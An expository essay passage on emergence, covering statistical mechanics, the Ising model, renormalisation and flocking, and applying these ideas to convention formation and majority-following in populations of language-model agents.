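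*Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata* acknowledges that there is no obvious way yet to tell how much of a rise in complexity comes from structured input and how much from the system's own dynamics. Shalizi and colleagues suggest replacing the input with noise that has similar statistics and checking how much the rise changes. If the two robots still learned to take turns after receiving random messages instead of a timetable, the timetable would not explain their turn-taking. A researcher would still have to decide where to draw the system's boundary before using this test.

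### Heylighen's account

In *Why Emergence and Self-Organization are Conceptually Simple, Common and Natural*, Heylighen (2025) brings the two ideas back together by deriving emergent wholes from self-organisation. Heylighen defines a property as a relation between a system's input and its output. A red ball, for example, receives white light and reflects red light. Components form a whole when the output of some regularly becomes the input of others, and the whole can then respond in ways that no component does. For instance, a yellow object behind blue glass looks green, although neither is green by itself.

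In nature, such connections arise when components meet at random. Unstable arrangements fall apart and stable ones last, and a lasting arrangement limits what its components can do. In iron, a few atoms happen to align, their combined field influences their neighbours, and the alignment spreads. People whose norms differ from their neighbours' come into conflict with them and tend to conform, until the whole group shares the same norms. The language-model convention forms in much the same way, so it should count as emergent, as the magnet does.

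Even on this account, emergence does not always require self-organisation. A car's top speed is emergent, but a designer arranged the parts. The gas is a harder case because Heylighen gives temperature as a classic emergent property, but also holds that emergent properties arise only in wholes. He calls an unbounded gas a mere aggregate, because any molecule can collide with any other. To make these claims consistent, Heylighen would have to say that a container makes a gas a whole.

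Heylighen also argues that emergent properties are irreducible because quantum chance, amplified by feedback, helps determine which stable arrangement the components reach. That would explain why nobody can predict which way a magnet will point, but it does not show that an explanation based on the atoms, their interactions and the chance events leaves anything out. Bedau's definition of weak emergence already includes chance events among the given facts. Replaying a simulated population with the same random draws removes chance, yet the winning letter still limits the agents' choices.

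## How does statistical mechanics explain emergence?

As a material cools, it becomes a magnet at a predictable temperature, even though the direction it will point is random. Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that explains such regularities. Physicists assign a probability to each possible arrangement of the particles, instead of following every particle, and then work out what nearly all the likely arrangements have in common.

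### Pressure as an average

Suppose a molecule of mass M bounces between two opposite walls of a box, a distance L apart, at speed v. Each time it hits the right-hand wall it reverses direction, which gives the wall a momentum of 2Mv. It returns every 2L/v seconds, so the average force is Mv²/L. Adding up the forces from N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure:

P = N × M × (average of v²) / V

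Here V is the volume of the box. To get the gas law from this, we also need to say what temperature is in molecular terms. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) uses this step as a simple example of a "bridge law", a statement that links a term in one theory to a term in another. Temperature is proportional to the molecules' average kinetic energy, so M × (average of v²) equals kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. The pressure is then NkT/V.

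This law leaves out almost everything about the molecules, including each one's position and speed. McKenzie (2025) writes in *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science* that the law for a gas of weakly interacting particles is the same whether the particles are treated as classical or quantum objects. The average is also steady, because random deviations in a total over N molecules grow only as √N and so shrink relative to the total as N increases. For the 10²² or more molecules in a litre of air, the deviations are about one part in 10¹¹.

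The gas example shows how a simple law can come from an enormous number of details, but gas molecules barely influence one another. Physicists use magnets to study how interaction produces order.

### The Ising model

The Ising model is the standard model of a magnet. Ernst Ising solved its one-dimensional version in 1925. Atoms sit at the points of a lattice, and each one points up (+1) or down (−1). Each pair of neighbours contributes an energy of −J if they point the same way and +J if they point in opposite directions. An arrangement with total energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT).

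In this formula, the temperature T determines how strongly an arrangement's energy affects its probability. When T is low, low-energy arrangements are far more probable than the rest, so neighbours are mostly parallel. When T is high, energy makes little difference, and the system is usually disordered because disordered arrangements vastly outnumber ordered ones.

The order parameter is the magnetisation m, the average of all the +1s and −1s. It is 0 when half the atoms point each way, and +1 or −1 when they all point the same way.

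Reversing every atom in a magnet at once leaves the energy unchanged, because parallel pairs stay parallel. The rules are therefore the same for up and down, yet in a cold magnet most atoms point up or most point down. Physicists call this mismatch between the rules and the magnet's state broken symmetry.

### A calculation, and where it goes wrong

Calculating m exactly is hard because each atom depends on its neighbours, which depend on their own neighbours, and so on. Mean-field theory avoids the problem by replacing an atom's actual neighbours with average ones. If an atom has z neighbours and each has an average value of m, the atom's energy is −zJm when it points up and +zJm when it points down. Writing h for zJm/kT, the two probabilities are proportional to e^h and e^(−h). The atom's average value is therefore

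(e^h − e^(−h)) / (e^h + e^(−h)) = tanh h

But this atom is no different from the others, so its average must also be m:

m = tanh(zJm/kT)

On a square lattice, z = 4, so at kT = 3J the equation becomes m = tanh(4m/3). One can solve it by guessing a value for m, calculating the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.58, then 0.65, then 0.70, and settles at about 0.78, which means that about 89% of the atoms point up. By symmetry, −0.78 is also a solution. So is 0, but it is unstable because any small positive guess grows towards 0.78.

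At kT = 5J, the same guess of 0.5 gives 0.38, then 0.29, and keeps shrinking toward zero. When m is small, each round multiplies it by roughly 4J/kT. This factor is less than 1 when kT is above 4J, so the only solution is m = 0. When kT is below 4J, the factor is greater than 1 and a slight majority grows. Mean-field theory therefore predicts a phase transition at kT = 4J.

The predicted magnetisation of 0.78 at 3J is wrong. The true value is 0, because the square lattice orders only below about 2.27J, as Lars Onsager's exact solution showed in 1944. His solution also confirmed that interactions between neighbours alone can produce order across a whole lattice. McKenzie recounts that many scientists had not been convinced of this.

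Mean-field theory leaves out the patches of aligned atoms that break up the order at 3J. An atom inside a patch of downs has four neighbours pointing down, which keep it down even if most of the lattice points up. In mean-field theory, that atom's neighbours have an average of +0.78 instead, so it soon flips back up.

The error depends on the lattice. These are the values of kT below which each one orders:

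| Lattice | Neighbours | Mean-field prediction | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 2J | 0 |
| Square | 4 | 4J | 2.27J |
| Cubic | 6 | 6J | 4.51J |

For the chain, mean-field theory predicts a phase transition that doesn't exist. A break between a stretch of up spins and a stretch of down spins adds only 2J of energy, however long the stretches are, so at any temperature above zero a long enough chain will contain breaks. When each spin has more neighbours, the average approximates its actual surroundings better, and the prediction improves.

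### Why different materials behave alike

As a magnet warms towards its critical temperature T_c, its magnetisation falls to zero in proportion to (T_c − T)^β. The critical exponent β is 1/2 in mean-field theory, 1/8 on the square lattice and about 0.326 on the cubic lattice. Halving the distance to the critical temperature therefore lowers the magnetisation by 29%, 8% or 20% respectively.

Critical temperatures differ from one material to the next, but many materials share the same exponents, which physicists call universality. McKenzie's examples are magnets whose atoms point along a single axis, liquids turning into gases, alloys of two metals, and mixtures of two liquids. The order parameter for a liquid turning into a gas is based on density instead of magnetisation, but it vanishes with the same exponent. A material's exponents depend mainly on its number of dimensions and the symmetry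 of its order parameter.

The explanation is renormalisation, a form of repeated coarse-graining. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, sets out its three steps:

1. Describe the system by a few numbers, such as the strength of the interaction between neighbours and the temperature.
2. Replace each small block of atoms with a single "atom" that points the way most of the block does, and shrink the picture to the original spacing. Find the numbers that describe this new lattice.
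3. Repeat, and watch how the numbers change.

The chain is simple enough to do exactly. Let K stand for J/kT. If one removes every second atom, the remaining atoms behave like another Ising chain, with a new value K′ given by

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

Starting from K = 1, this gives 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. At large enough scales, the atoms hardly affect one another. The same happens from any finite starting value, which again shows that the chain never orders above zero temperature.

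On the square lattice, K shrinks towards zero if it starts below its critical value of about 0.44 and grows if it starts above it. If K starts exactly at the critical value, it does not change, and physicists call this a fixed point. The magnet then looks statistically the same at every scale, with patches nested inside larger patches.

Most micro-level details appear in the description as extra numbers, such as the strength of a weak interaction between atoms two sites apart. Near the fixed point, these numbers shrink with every round of coarse-graining, so two materials that differ only in such details end up with the same description. They also have the same exponents, because the exponents depend on how fast the few surviving numbers grow as the system moves away from the fixed point, and the fixed point determines those growth rates.

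Some microscopic details still affect large-scale behaviour, including how the atoms are arranged. A chain and a square lattice of identical atoms can behave quite differently. McKenzie also describes atoms whose energy is lower when neighbours point in opposite directions. These atoms can order on a square lattice, with ups and downs alternating like the colours on a chessboard, but not on a triangular lattice, because three atoms that are all neighbours cannot each point opposite to the other two.

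To apply renormalisation, a physicist needs some idea of the pattern before choosing how to coarse-grain. In a chain where neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions, K is negative, but squaring tanh K makes K′ positive, so the alternation vanishes after one step. Lavis and colleagues note that in this chain, grouping atoms in twos misses a fixed point that grouping them in threes reveals.

### Slow variables and fast ones

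A large-scale description can also omit details that change quickly. Near a transition, a few quantities change slowly while most disturbances die away fast. The fast quantities settle almost at once at values set by the slow ones, so one can eliminate them from the equations. The laser physicist Hermann Haken called this the slaving principle.

Suppose a slow quantity q and a fast quantity s change over time as follows:

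dq/dt = q − qs

ds/dt = −100s + q²

On its own, s would decay in about a hundredth of a second, while q takes about a second to change noticeably. So s stays close to q²/100, the value at which it stops changing. Substituting this into the first equation gives an equation in q alone, dq/dt = q − q³/100. Under this equation, a small positive q grows toward 10.

The same step would still leave a single equation if there were a thousand fast variables instead of one. In the liquid heated from below, the strength of the circulation corresponds to q, and the many small disturbances in the flow to s. Haken also used the term "order parameter" for the slow variables.

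The name "slaving" is misleading if it suggests that only q affects s, because s also keeps q from growing forever. The principle also requires s to settle much faster than q. If both took equally long, one could not replace s with q²/100.

### Is the whole more than applied particle physics?

Physicists agree on the calculations above but not on what they imply. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepts that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denies that this gives anyone the "ability to start from those laws and reconstruct the universe."

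His main evidence is broken symmetry, and his first example is ammonia, in which a nitrogen atom sits to one side of a triangle of hydrogen atoms. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through to the other side, which it does about 30 billion times a second, so on average the molecule is not lopsided. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and turns inside out at a tenth of the rate. Nobody has seen phosphorus trifluoride do this at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. The law is symmetric in every case, but its symmetry is less useful for predicting what a chemist will find as the molecules get bigger.

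Anderson adds that physicists knew every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it. The deduction was hard but possible, so superconductivity is not strongly emergent in the philosophers' sense. Anderson's argument better supports doing research at every level, because physicists who knew the laws of particles still did not know which macro-level concepts to look for.

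Laughlin and Pines argue in *The Theory of Everything* (2000) that some exact behavior of large systems must come from "higher organizing principles" such as broken symmetry. The quantum equation for electrons and atomic nuclei covers nearly everything in daily life, but they estimate that it can be solved accurately for only about ten particles. If describing one particle takes 100 numbers, describing ten takes 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. Yet some measurements on enormous numbers of particles give exact results. For example, the magnetic flux through a superconducting ring comes in units that depend only on constants of nature. Laughlin and Pines argue that an approximate calculation cannot predict an exact result like this.

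Laughlin and Pines use the term "quantum protectorate" for a stable state of matter whose low-energy behaviour depends only on a higher organizing principle. The simplest example is a crystal, which carries sound whatever its atoms are, so its sound reveals little about them. Laughlin and Pines conclude that nobody can deduce the exact effects from the micro-level equation, and that the effects would survive even if that equation were different.

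The second conclusion may well be right, but it does not support the first. A result that follows from many different premises can still be deduced from each of them. For example, the gas law holds for both classical and quantum molecules, and physicists can derive it from either description. An exact deduction also doesn't require solving the equation for every particle, because a proof based on symmetry covers every system with that symmetry.

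Protection makes it harder to infer what the parts are like from how the whole behaves. McKenzie notes that models that treat water molecules only as sets of point charges can reproduce the conditions under which water freezes and boils, sometimes in impressive detail. Someone who judged those models only by that success would get the wrong idea of what a water molecule is.

### Does emergence need an infinite system?

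Strictly speaking, no finite magnet has a phase transition. Physicists calculate a magnet's properties from the sum of e^(−E/kT) over all its arrangements. A finite sum of smooth terms is smooth, so the magnetisation cannot jump or change slope abruptly unless the magnet has infinitely many atoms. This was not obvious even to experts. Butterfield recalls that Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote at a meeting in 1937.

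In *Emergence, Singularities, and Symmetry Breaking*, Batterman (2009) argues that renormalisation is the right way to understand protectorates, and that singularities (points where a quantity jumps or becomes infinite) are crucial to understanding at least some emergent features of the world. On Lavis and colleagues' reading, he takes the limit of an infinitely large system to be essential to the method, even though all real magnets are finite. Universality is the main support for this view. Separate calculations from the atoms of a magnet and the molecules of a liquid explain each system, but not why the two share an exponent. Renormalisation explains this by leading both to the same fixed point, where patches occur at every size, with no upper limit.

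Butterfield replies that emergent behaviour appears before the limit. By emergence he means behaviour that is novel and robust compared with that of the parts or of smaller systems, and by reduction he means deduction using definitions that connect the two theories. For example, when a magnetic field changes from pointing down to pointing up, the average value of a single atom in the field rises gently, following tanh h, where h measures the strength of the field. The rise is steeper in a larger magnet.

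As a rough estimate of how much steeper the curve becomes, if 1,000 atoms were locked together, they would act as one magnet 1,000 times as strong, and their average would be tanh(1000h). Moving h from −0.01 to +0.01 would change a single atom's average from about −0.01 to about +0.01, but would change the locked atoms' average from almost exactly −1 to almost exactly +1. The curve would still be smooth, but on an ordinary scale it would look like a jump.

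Butterfield therefore claims that physicists can deduce a perfectly sharp transition from a theory that takes the infinite limit, so emergence in this strong sense is compatible with reduction. He also claims that a weaker version, the very steep rise, already occurs in finite magnets, and that only this version is physically real. He endorses Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system has a phase transition if the corresponding infinite system has a singularity. One can also require the finite system to be large enough, which would allow a kettle of water to boil but rule out a phase transition in four atoms on a square.

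Lavis and colleagues show that the range of temperatures over which a magnet's finite size is noticeable shrinks as a power of its width. For a three-dimensional Ising magnet of 10²³ atoms, their formula gives a range of very roughly a trillionth of the critical temperature. This explains why experiments seem to show true singularities, except in very thin films, where physicists have detected that the singularities are rounded. Lavis and colleagues add that physicists can obtain the critical exponents from the renormalisation steps near a fixed point without considering an infinite system.

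This weakens the claim that the limit is essential, though Lavis and colleagues still consider it an indispensable idealisation. Some peaks in the measured properties of finite systems never become transitions, however large the system gets, and the infinite system shows which ones do. *Emergence and singular limits* (2012) also challenges the argument, using an electrical-style oscillator to show that a full micro-level explanation can exist even where there is a singular limit. Batterman is still right that explaining universality requires comparing many systems, which no derivation for a single material does.

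Butterfield can reconcile emergence with reduction partly because he defines emergent behavior as novel and robust, which allows it to be deducible too. Anyone who uses "emergent" in Broad's sense, which excludes deducible behavior, can reject this definition, but then can't use the magnet as an example of emergence.

### A definition without surprise

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, try to define emergence without mentioning novelty or surprise, which they regard as subjective. Their test compares two predictions. To predict where the Earth will be next year, one could calculate the motion of every particle in it over the year and then find the position of its centre of mass. Or one could find the current position and momentum of the centre of mass and apply Newton's laws to those alone. If the two answers at least approximately agree, the macro-level theory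 emerges from the micro-level one. Most ways of discarding information fail this test. For example, the Earth's position without its momentum is not enough to predict where it will go next.

Carroll and Parola distinguish four types, whose numbers have nothing to do with Fromm's or Bar-Yam's:

- **Type 0** passes the test without any division into parts. Their example is classical mechanics emerging from quantum mechanics.
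- **Type 1**, or local emergence, builds each macro-level part out of particular micro-level parts that are close together. If a short formula connects the levels, as it does for the density of a fluid, the emergence is direct (1a). If one has to list the patterns case by case, as with gliders in the Game of Life, it is incompressible (1b).
- **Type 2**, or nonlocal emergence, involves macro-level quantities that depend on widely scattered parts. A treaty between countries is an example.
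- **Type 3**, or augmented emergence, adds macro-level variables that the micro-level facts do not determine. This is close to strong emergence, and they see no reason in current physics to expect it among particles.

The magnet is Type 1, even though its magnetisation is shared by the whole material, because blocks of atoms still interact only with nearby blocks. The test needs a rule for how the magnet changes over time. The original Ising model lacks one, but physicists have since added such rules.

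This test alone is too easy to pass, because a theory that put every possible state under one label would always predict the right label but would be uninformative. A useful macro-level theory must also distinguish between states that matter. Carroll and Parola leave open how to measure the patterns that make this possible.

Not all physicists define emergence by prediction. McKenzie's review uses the minimal definition, a property that the parts lack, and lists universality among the features that nobody has shown to be necessary or sufficient for emergence. But the minimal definition also includes the clock, and it doesn't account for what physicists have learned from the magnet. Their explanations support a narrower definition, in which a macro-level law is emergent if it is robust, meaning that it holds across most differences in micro-level detail and can be used without knowing them.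 A law can meet this definition even if it can be deduced from the atoms. It also doesn't have to be surprising, since a phase transition is still emergent to physicists who are familiar with it.

In this sense, emergence is a property of particular laws and comes in degrees. A magnet's critical exponents are the same in many materials, while its critical temperature depends directly on J. Gas pressure and the order in a magnet are among the clearest cases, although several earlier definitions excluded gas pressure or barely admitted it. The ant trail, the traffic jam and the language-model convention are emergent if they follow laws that stay the same when the ants, drivers or models are different.

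## Do the explanations from physics carry over to agents?

Flocks of birds are the best candidates for physics-like laws among agents. A large flock contains many similar birds, each responding to a few others, so physicists can study it with the tools they developed for magnets. Populations of language-model agents also behave like magnets in some ways, but their behavior depends much more on which model they run on, which words they choose between, and how many agents there are.

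### Flocks

Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues (1995), in *Novel Type of Phase Transition in a System of Self-Driven Particles*, reduced flocking to one rule. Every bird moves across a flat surface at the same constant speed v. At each step, it takes the average direction of all the birds within a fixed distance, including itself, and adds a random error. The order parameter is the length of the birds' combined velocity, divided by what it would be if they all flew the same way:

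φ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N × v)

Suppose three birds are within range of one another, two flying east and one flying north. Their velocities add up to an arrow that reaches 2 units east and 1 unit north. Its length is √5, or about 2.24, so φ is 2.24/3, or about 0.75. At the next step, all three turn to about 27 degrees north of east, apart from their random errors.

When the errors are small, the whole flock ends up flying one way, even though the rule favours no direction. When the errors are large, the headings cancel out and φ is close to 0. In simulations of up to 10,000 birds, φ seemed to fall smoothly to zero as the noise increased, just as a magnet loses its order, with a critical exponent of about 0.45.

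Grégoire and Chaté (2004), in *Onset of Collective and Cohesive Motion*, simulated larger systems and found that φ jumps. Near the critical noise level, the birds gather in dense bands that move through a sparse, disordered crowd. A bird in a dense region averages over more neighbours, so it aligns better, and aligned birds stay together. The transition therefore resembles boiling, where liquid and vapour coexist. Atoms fixed to a lattice cannot bunch up like this. The bands need room to form, so they did not appear in the smaller simulations, and the exponent of 0.45 was not a law of flocking. Since simulations of 10,000 birds can suggest the wrong kind of transition, experiments with a few dozen agents are unlikely to show which kind occurs.

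*Long-Range Order in a Two-Dimensional Dynamical XY Model* (Toner and Tu, 1995) showed that movement also lets a two-dimensional flock stay ordered where a comparable magnet cannot. The atoms of an Ising magnet point only up or down, and on a square lattice they can order. But if atoms can point in any direction within a plane, the Mermin–Wagner theorem rules out long-range order in two dimensions at any temperature above zero, provided that the system is in equilibrium and the interactions are short-range.

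A rough calculation shows why. Each bird keeps making small, independent errors, which others copy. Suppose that after a time t an error has spread over an area A. That area has received a number of errors proportional to A × t. Because they partly cancel, their total grows only as √(At), and each bird's share is

√(At) / A = √(t/A)

In the magnet, errors spread by diffusion, so A grows in proportion to t and the share never shrinks. A full calculation shows that errors at all scales add up and destroy the long-range order. In a flock, a bird with a slightly wrong heading drifts sideways and meets new neighbours, so errors spread faster, A grows faster than t, and the errors average out. Toner's own 2012 reanalysis left the exact exponents in doubt but upheld the long-range order.

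Real birds follow a different rule from Vicsek's. Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues (2008), in *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behavior Depends on Topological Rather than Metric Distance*, reconstructed the three-dimensional positions of starlings over Rome. A starling's nearest neighbours tend to be at its sides rather than in front or behind. This tendency fades with more distant neighbours, and they used the point where it disappears to estimate how far a bird's interactions reach. The limit was six or seven neighbours in both sparse and dense flocks, however many metres away those neighbours were. In their simulations, flocks with this rule held together better under attack from a predator than flocks whose birds interacted within a fixed distance.

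The change matters in theory, because a bird that follows a fixed number of neighbours does not align better in a crowd. *Relevance of Metric-Free Interactions in Flocking Phenomena* (Ginelli and Chaté, 2010) accordingly found a smooth transition without bands. *Fluctuation-Induced Phase Separation in Metric and Topological Models of Collective Motion* (Martin, Chaté and colleagues, 2021) later concluded that random fluctuations bring the bands back even in such models. Flocking still occurs after large changes to the rule, but physicists took more than 25 years to work out which of its details also stay the same.

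### Conventions among language-model agents

The letter-matching experiment of Ashery and colleagues is a version of the naming game, a model of how a shared vocabulary forms. In the standard game, a speaker offers a listener a word. If the listener already knows the word, both forget every other word. Otherwise, the listener adds it to its list. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes two ways in which language-model listeners depart from these rules: a missed collapse, when a listener rejects a word it knows, and a repaint, when it replaces its whole list with a word it has never seen.

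Despite such differences, the overall course of the game is similar. With three of the four models Ashery and colleagues tested, populations of 24 agents agreed within about 15 rounds, where a round has as many interactions as there are agents. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did populations choosing from 26 letters. Several letters were about equally popular before one quickly took over. Ashery and colleagues call this symmetry breaking, as in a magnet.

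The comparison is inexact, because the agents' rules do favour some letters. In the test with the letters Q and M, an agent that had first played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, the agent chose Q only 45% of the time. An atom in an Ising magnet would show no such difference. The language-model population is more like a magnet in a weak external field, except that the bias appears only once the agents have some history.

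This bias also affects how easily a convention can be overturned. Ashery and colleagues took populations that had fully agreed on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the convention. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to a majority of 67%. Populations running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

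### Why the size of the group matters

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the experiment to much larger populations. They tabulated how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used the table to simulate the agents. Direct runs of the models gave closely matching results.

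The experiments covered four models and eleven pairs of words, including pairs that touch on social prejudice. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. For example, single Llama agents slightly preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Given "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies, but populations converged on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two.

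The outcome became more certain as the populations grew. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown, and in 72%, 98% and 100% at successively larger sizes. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

A magnet in a weak field behaves similarly, because atoms that are locked together act as a single, stronger magnet. If one atom points up 50.5% of the time, ten locked atoms point up 55% of the time, a hundred 88% of the time, and a thousand practically always. This is only an analogy, since agents have no energy, but it explains why testing a single agent can miss a small bias that matters in a population.

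Flint and colleagues borrowed a more exact tool from physics, a mean-field equation for an infinitely large population. If x_k is the fraction of agents whose memory is in state k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

Here P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term represents agents leaving state k, and the sum represents agents entering it. Above the threshold size, simulations followed this equation. It also predicted the few cases in which large Llama populations never agreed, such as those choosing between "old" and "young". The equation is a partial shortcut in Bedau's sense because the amount of computation it requires does not depend on the number of agents, but it still has to be solved step by step in time.

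An outcome that is certain is hard to call a convention, because conventions are usually understood to be arbitrary, meaning that the community could equally well have settled on something else. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that some large populations never reach the alternative from the same starting point, even though they would keep to it if they started with it. The same game can therefore lead to a real convention in a small group, while the outcome in a large group is fixed in advance.

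### Newer tests of the convention result

Barrie and Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models were trained on descriptions of the naming game and are reproducing its known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer that agents without individual bias still produced a collective one. This is a good reply about bias, because the training text could not have included which letter a particular model would favour. It is a weaker defence of the agreement itself, because the literature already describes that result.

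*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* tested twelve small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ten of them formed conventions in most runs, so that part of the result holds up. Rewarding mismatches instead did not reverse the agreement, which is hard to explain if the agents were choosing names only for the points. Part of the agreement came from a preference the agents already shared for particular names.

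The study could estimate a tipping point for seven models, and none fell within the human range of 21 to 25%. Two populations changed their convention with a committed minority of 20%, and five needed 30% or more. In two further models, even a minority of 40% failed to overturn the convention.

*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates shared preference from influence more directly. It places agents on a square lattice, like atoms, and estimates how strongly each agent responds to its neighbours and how strongly it favours one answer. In all three open-weight models it covers, this bias outweighed the neighbours' influence. Such agents agree mainly because they share a bias, much as compass needles align because they all respond to the same field.

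### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found the closest match with a magnet. They showed an agent a list of all the other agents and the opinion each supported, and asked which of the two opinions it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and no reason to prefer either. If m is the average opinion, from −1 to +1, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

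P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Except for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the models De Marzo and colleagues compared differed only in β, which the researchers call the majority force. When β is 0, agents choose at random, and when it is very large, they always follow the majority.

This leads to the mean-field equation for a magnet, m = tanh(βm), with β in place of zJ/kT. A lasting majority is possible only if β is above 1. But De Marzo and colleagues wanted unanimity, which is harder to reach. When nearly everyone agrees, the probability that an agent picks the minority opinion is about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time. Unanimity comes quickly only if this number is around 1 or less, which requires

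β > ½ ln N

With β = 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter and soon agrees completely by chance. A group of 1,000 has about 20 dissenters, and they will almost never all switch at once.

For most models, β also fell as the list grew. The group size at which it dropped below ½ ln N was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. De Marzo and colleagues found that this critical size rose with a model's score on a general knowledge test. They compared the critical size with the limit of about 200 that the anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed for informal human groups. The comparison is loose, because Dunbar's number concerns how many relationships a person can maintain, while the agents only had to read a list.

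*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slight majorities perfectly at every size tested, so they showed no critical size. GPT-4o's majority force still declined, but the decline stopped when the instructions included the totals for each opinion. Itkin concludes that the critical size is a limit on perception and not a phase transition.

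That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, when Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its answers did not get worse with longer lists, and De Marzo and colleagues had found no major differences in simple counting. The older models could apparently find the majority when asked to, but did not reliably do so when asked which opinion they wanted to support. Second, Itkin counts a model as having no critical size if its β stays above 1, but a β above 1 guarantees only a majority, not unanimity. One DeepSeek model had a β of about 1.9 at all sizes. By De Marzo and colleagues' criterion, its groups would no longer reach unanimity quickly beyond about e^3.8, or 45 agents.

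The tanh curve also depended on a careful choice of names for the opinions. Models were biased towards some names, so De Marzo and colleagues used arbitrary letters and swapped them at random, which in physical terms cancelled the external field. With "yes" and "no", the bias towards "yes" was too strong for swapping to remove, and the curve no longer fitted.

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, restored the field and replaced the full list with a network. Each of 32 agents had its own expertise or personality and received messages from friendly and unfriendly connections over eight rounds. The questions were mathematics problems or political statements. To model an agent's next answer, El and colleagues added up the influence of its connections and its own leaning, then converted the total into a probability with the same S-shaped curve. They fitted the strength of each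 influence to data from about 10,000 groups.

The model predicted an agent's next answer on new questions with 75 to 86% accuracy, on a score where copying the agent's present opinion earns 50%. For a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 80 to 82%. A version in which every agent followed the population's average scored only 54 to 74%, so including the network of connections improved the predictions. But the standard magnet model, with one strength for all connections, sometimes did no better than chance. El and colleagues needed separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly connections. They also found that agents with the correct answer influenced their neighbours more than agents with a wrong one.

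The form of the physicists' law therefore carries over to agents better than its simplicity does. If robustness is the standard for emergence, then language-model populations' tendency to reach a convention is emergent, because it appears across most models and group sizes. The winning letter and the tipping point don't meet that standard, since they vary between models.

### What is lost with agents

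A physicist can ignore most details of a magnet because it contains an enormous number of nearly identical atoms. Random deviations in an average are negligible for a litre of air but come to about 20% for 24 agents. Having so few agents also blurs transitions. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same agents, network and question, and the runs often ended in different kinds of outcome. Their model reproduced how common each outcome was but could not reliably predict which one a given group would reach.

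Differences between agents make the explanations from physics even harder to apply. One committed agent in 48 overturned a convention, whereas no single atom can reverse a magnet. Universality is also weaker, because details that should be irrelevant can determine the outcome. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, one model formed a convention in 90% of runs when its instructions described the agent's character in a sentence, and in none when they gave the same information as a table. By contrast, *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* cites a lattice study in which new wording changed the strength of the agents' influence but left their collective behaviour much the same. Both results could be right, because a small change in strength has little effect in most conditions but can determine whether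 the system is ordered or disordered near a critical value.

Agents are also not in equilibrium. A physicist can predict the state of a magnet at equilibrium from the energies of its arrangements, without knowing its history, but no such method covers agents in general. In the two-word game, a population that has fully agreed on a stable convention keeps it, whereas a finite magnet above absolute zero eventually reverses. When El and colleagues report that their groups lie below a critical "social temperature", the temperature is a number that scales the influences in their fitted model, and nobody has measured it independently in the agents.

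Some things that are impossible at equilibrium become possible away from it, as Toner and Tu showed with flocks. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) compare their agents to Prigogine's dissipative structures, with the flow of text playing the role of energy. Groups of three agents, with no memory of earlier turns, shared a text store whose contents became garbled and disappeared after about 16 cycles. The agents kept rewriting what they found, and themes and invented terms outlasted any single record. The comparison helps explain why the structure needs upkeep, but a system of three agents has no large-scale limit in which to look for a law.

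Renormalisation and phase diagrams both assume that the rules stay fixed while the system evolves, but an agent that learns changes its own rule. Flint and colleagues could get around this because their agents remembered only five interactions. With two words, each interaction has four possible outcomes, so a full memory can take only 4⁵, or 1,024, forms, and the rule for moving between them never changes. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and other papers study agents with far more freedom. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that keep lasting memories, write tools for one another and can decline to act when prompted. Such agents have too many possible states to list in a table of manageable size, and a slow variable cannot "enslave" the fast ones if the agents' rules change just as quickly.

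Many agents can perceive the macro-level state, which atoms cannot do. Mean-field theory is only approximate for a magnet on a lattice, but it describes De Marzo and colleagues' agents well because each agent sees everyone's opinion. Spatial dimension, which affects a magnet's critical exponents, therefore no longer plays a role. The strength of interaction can also depend on the size of the group. Adding atoms to a piece of iron does not weaken the force between neighbours, but adding names to the list of opinions each agent sees weakened the majority force in several models.

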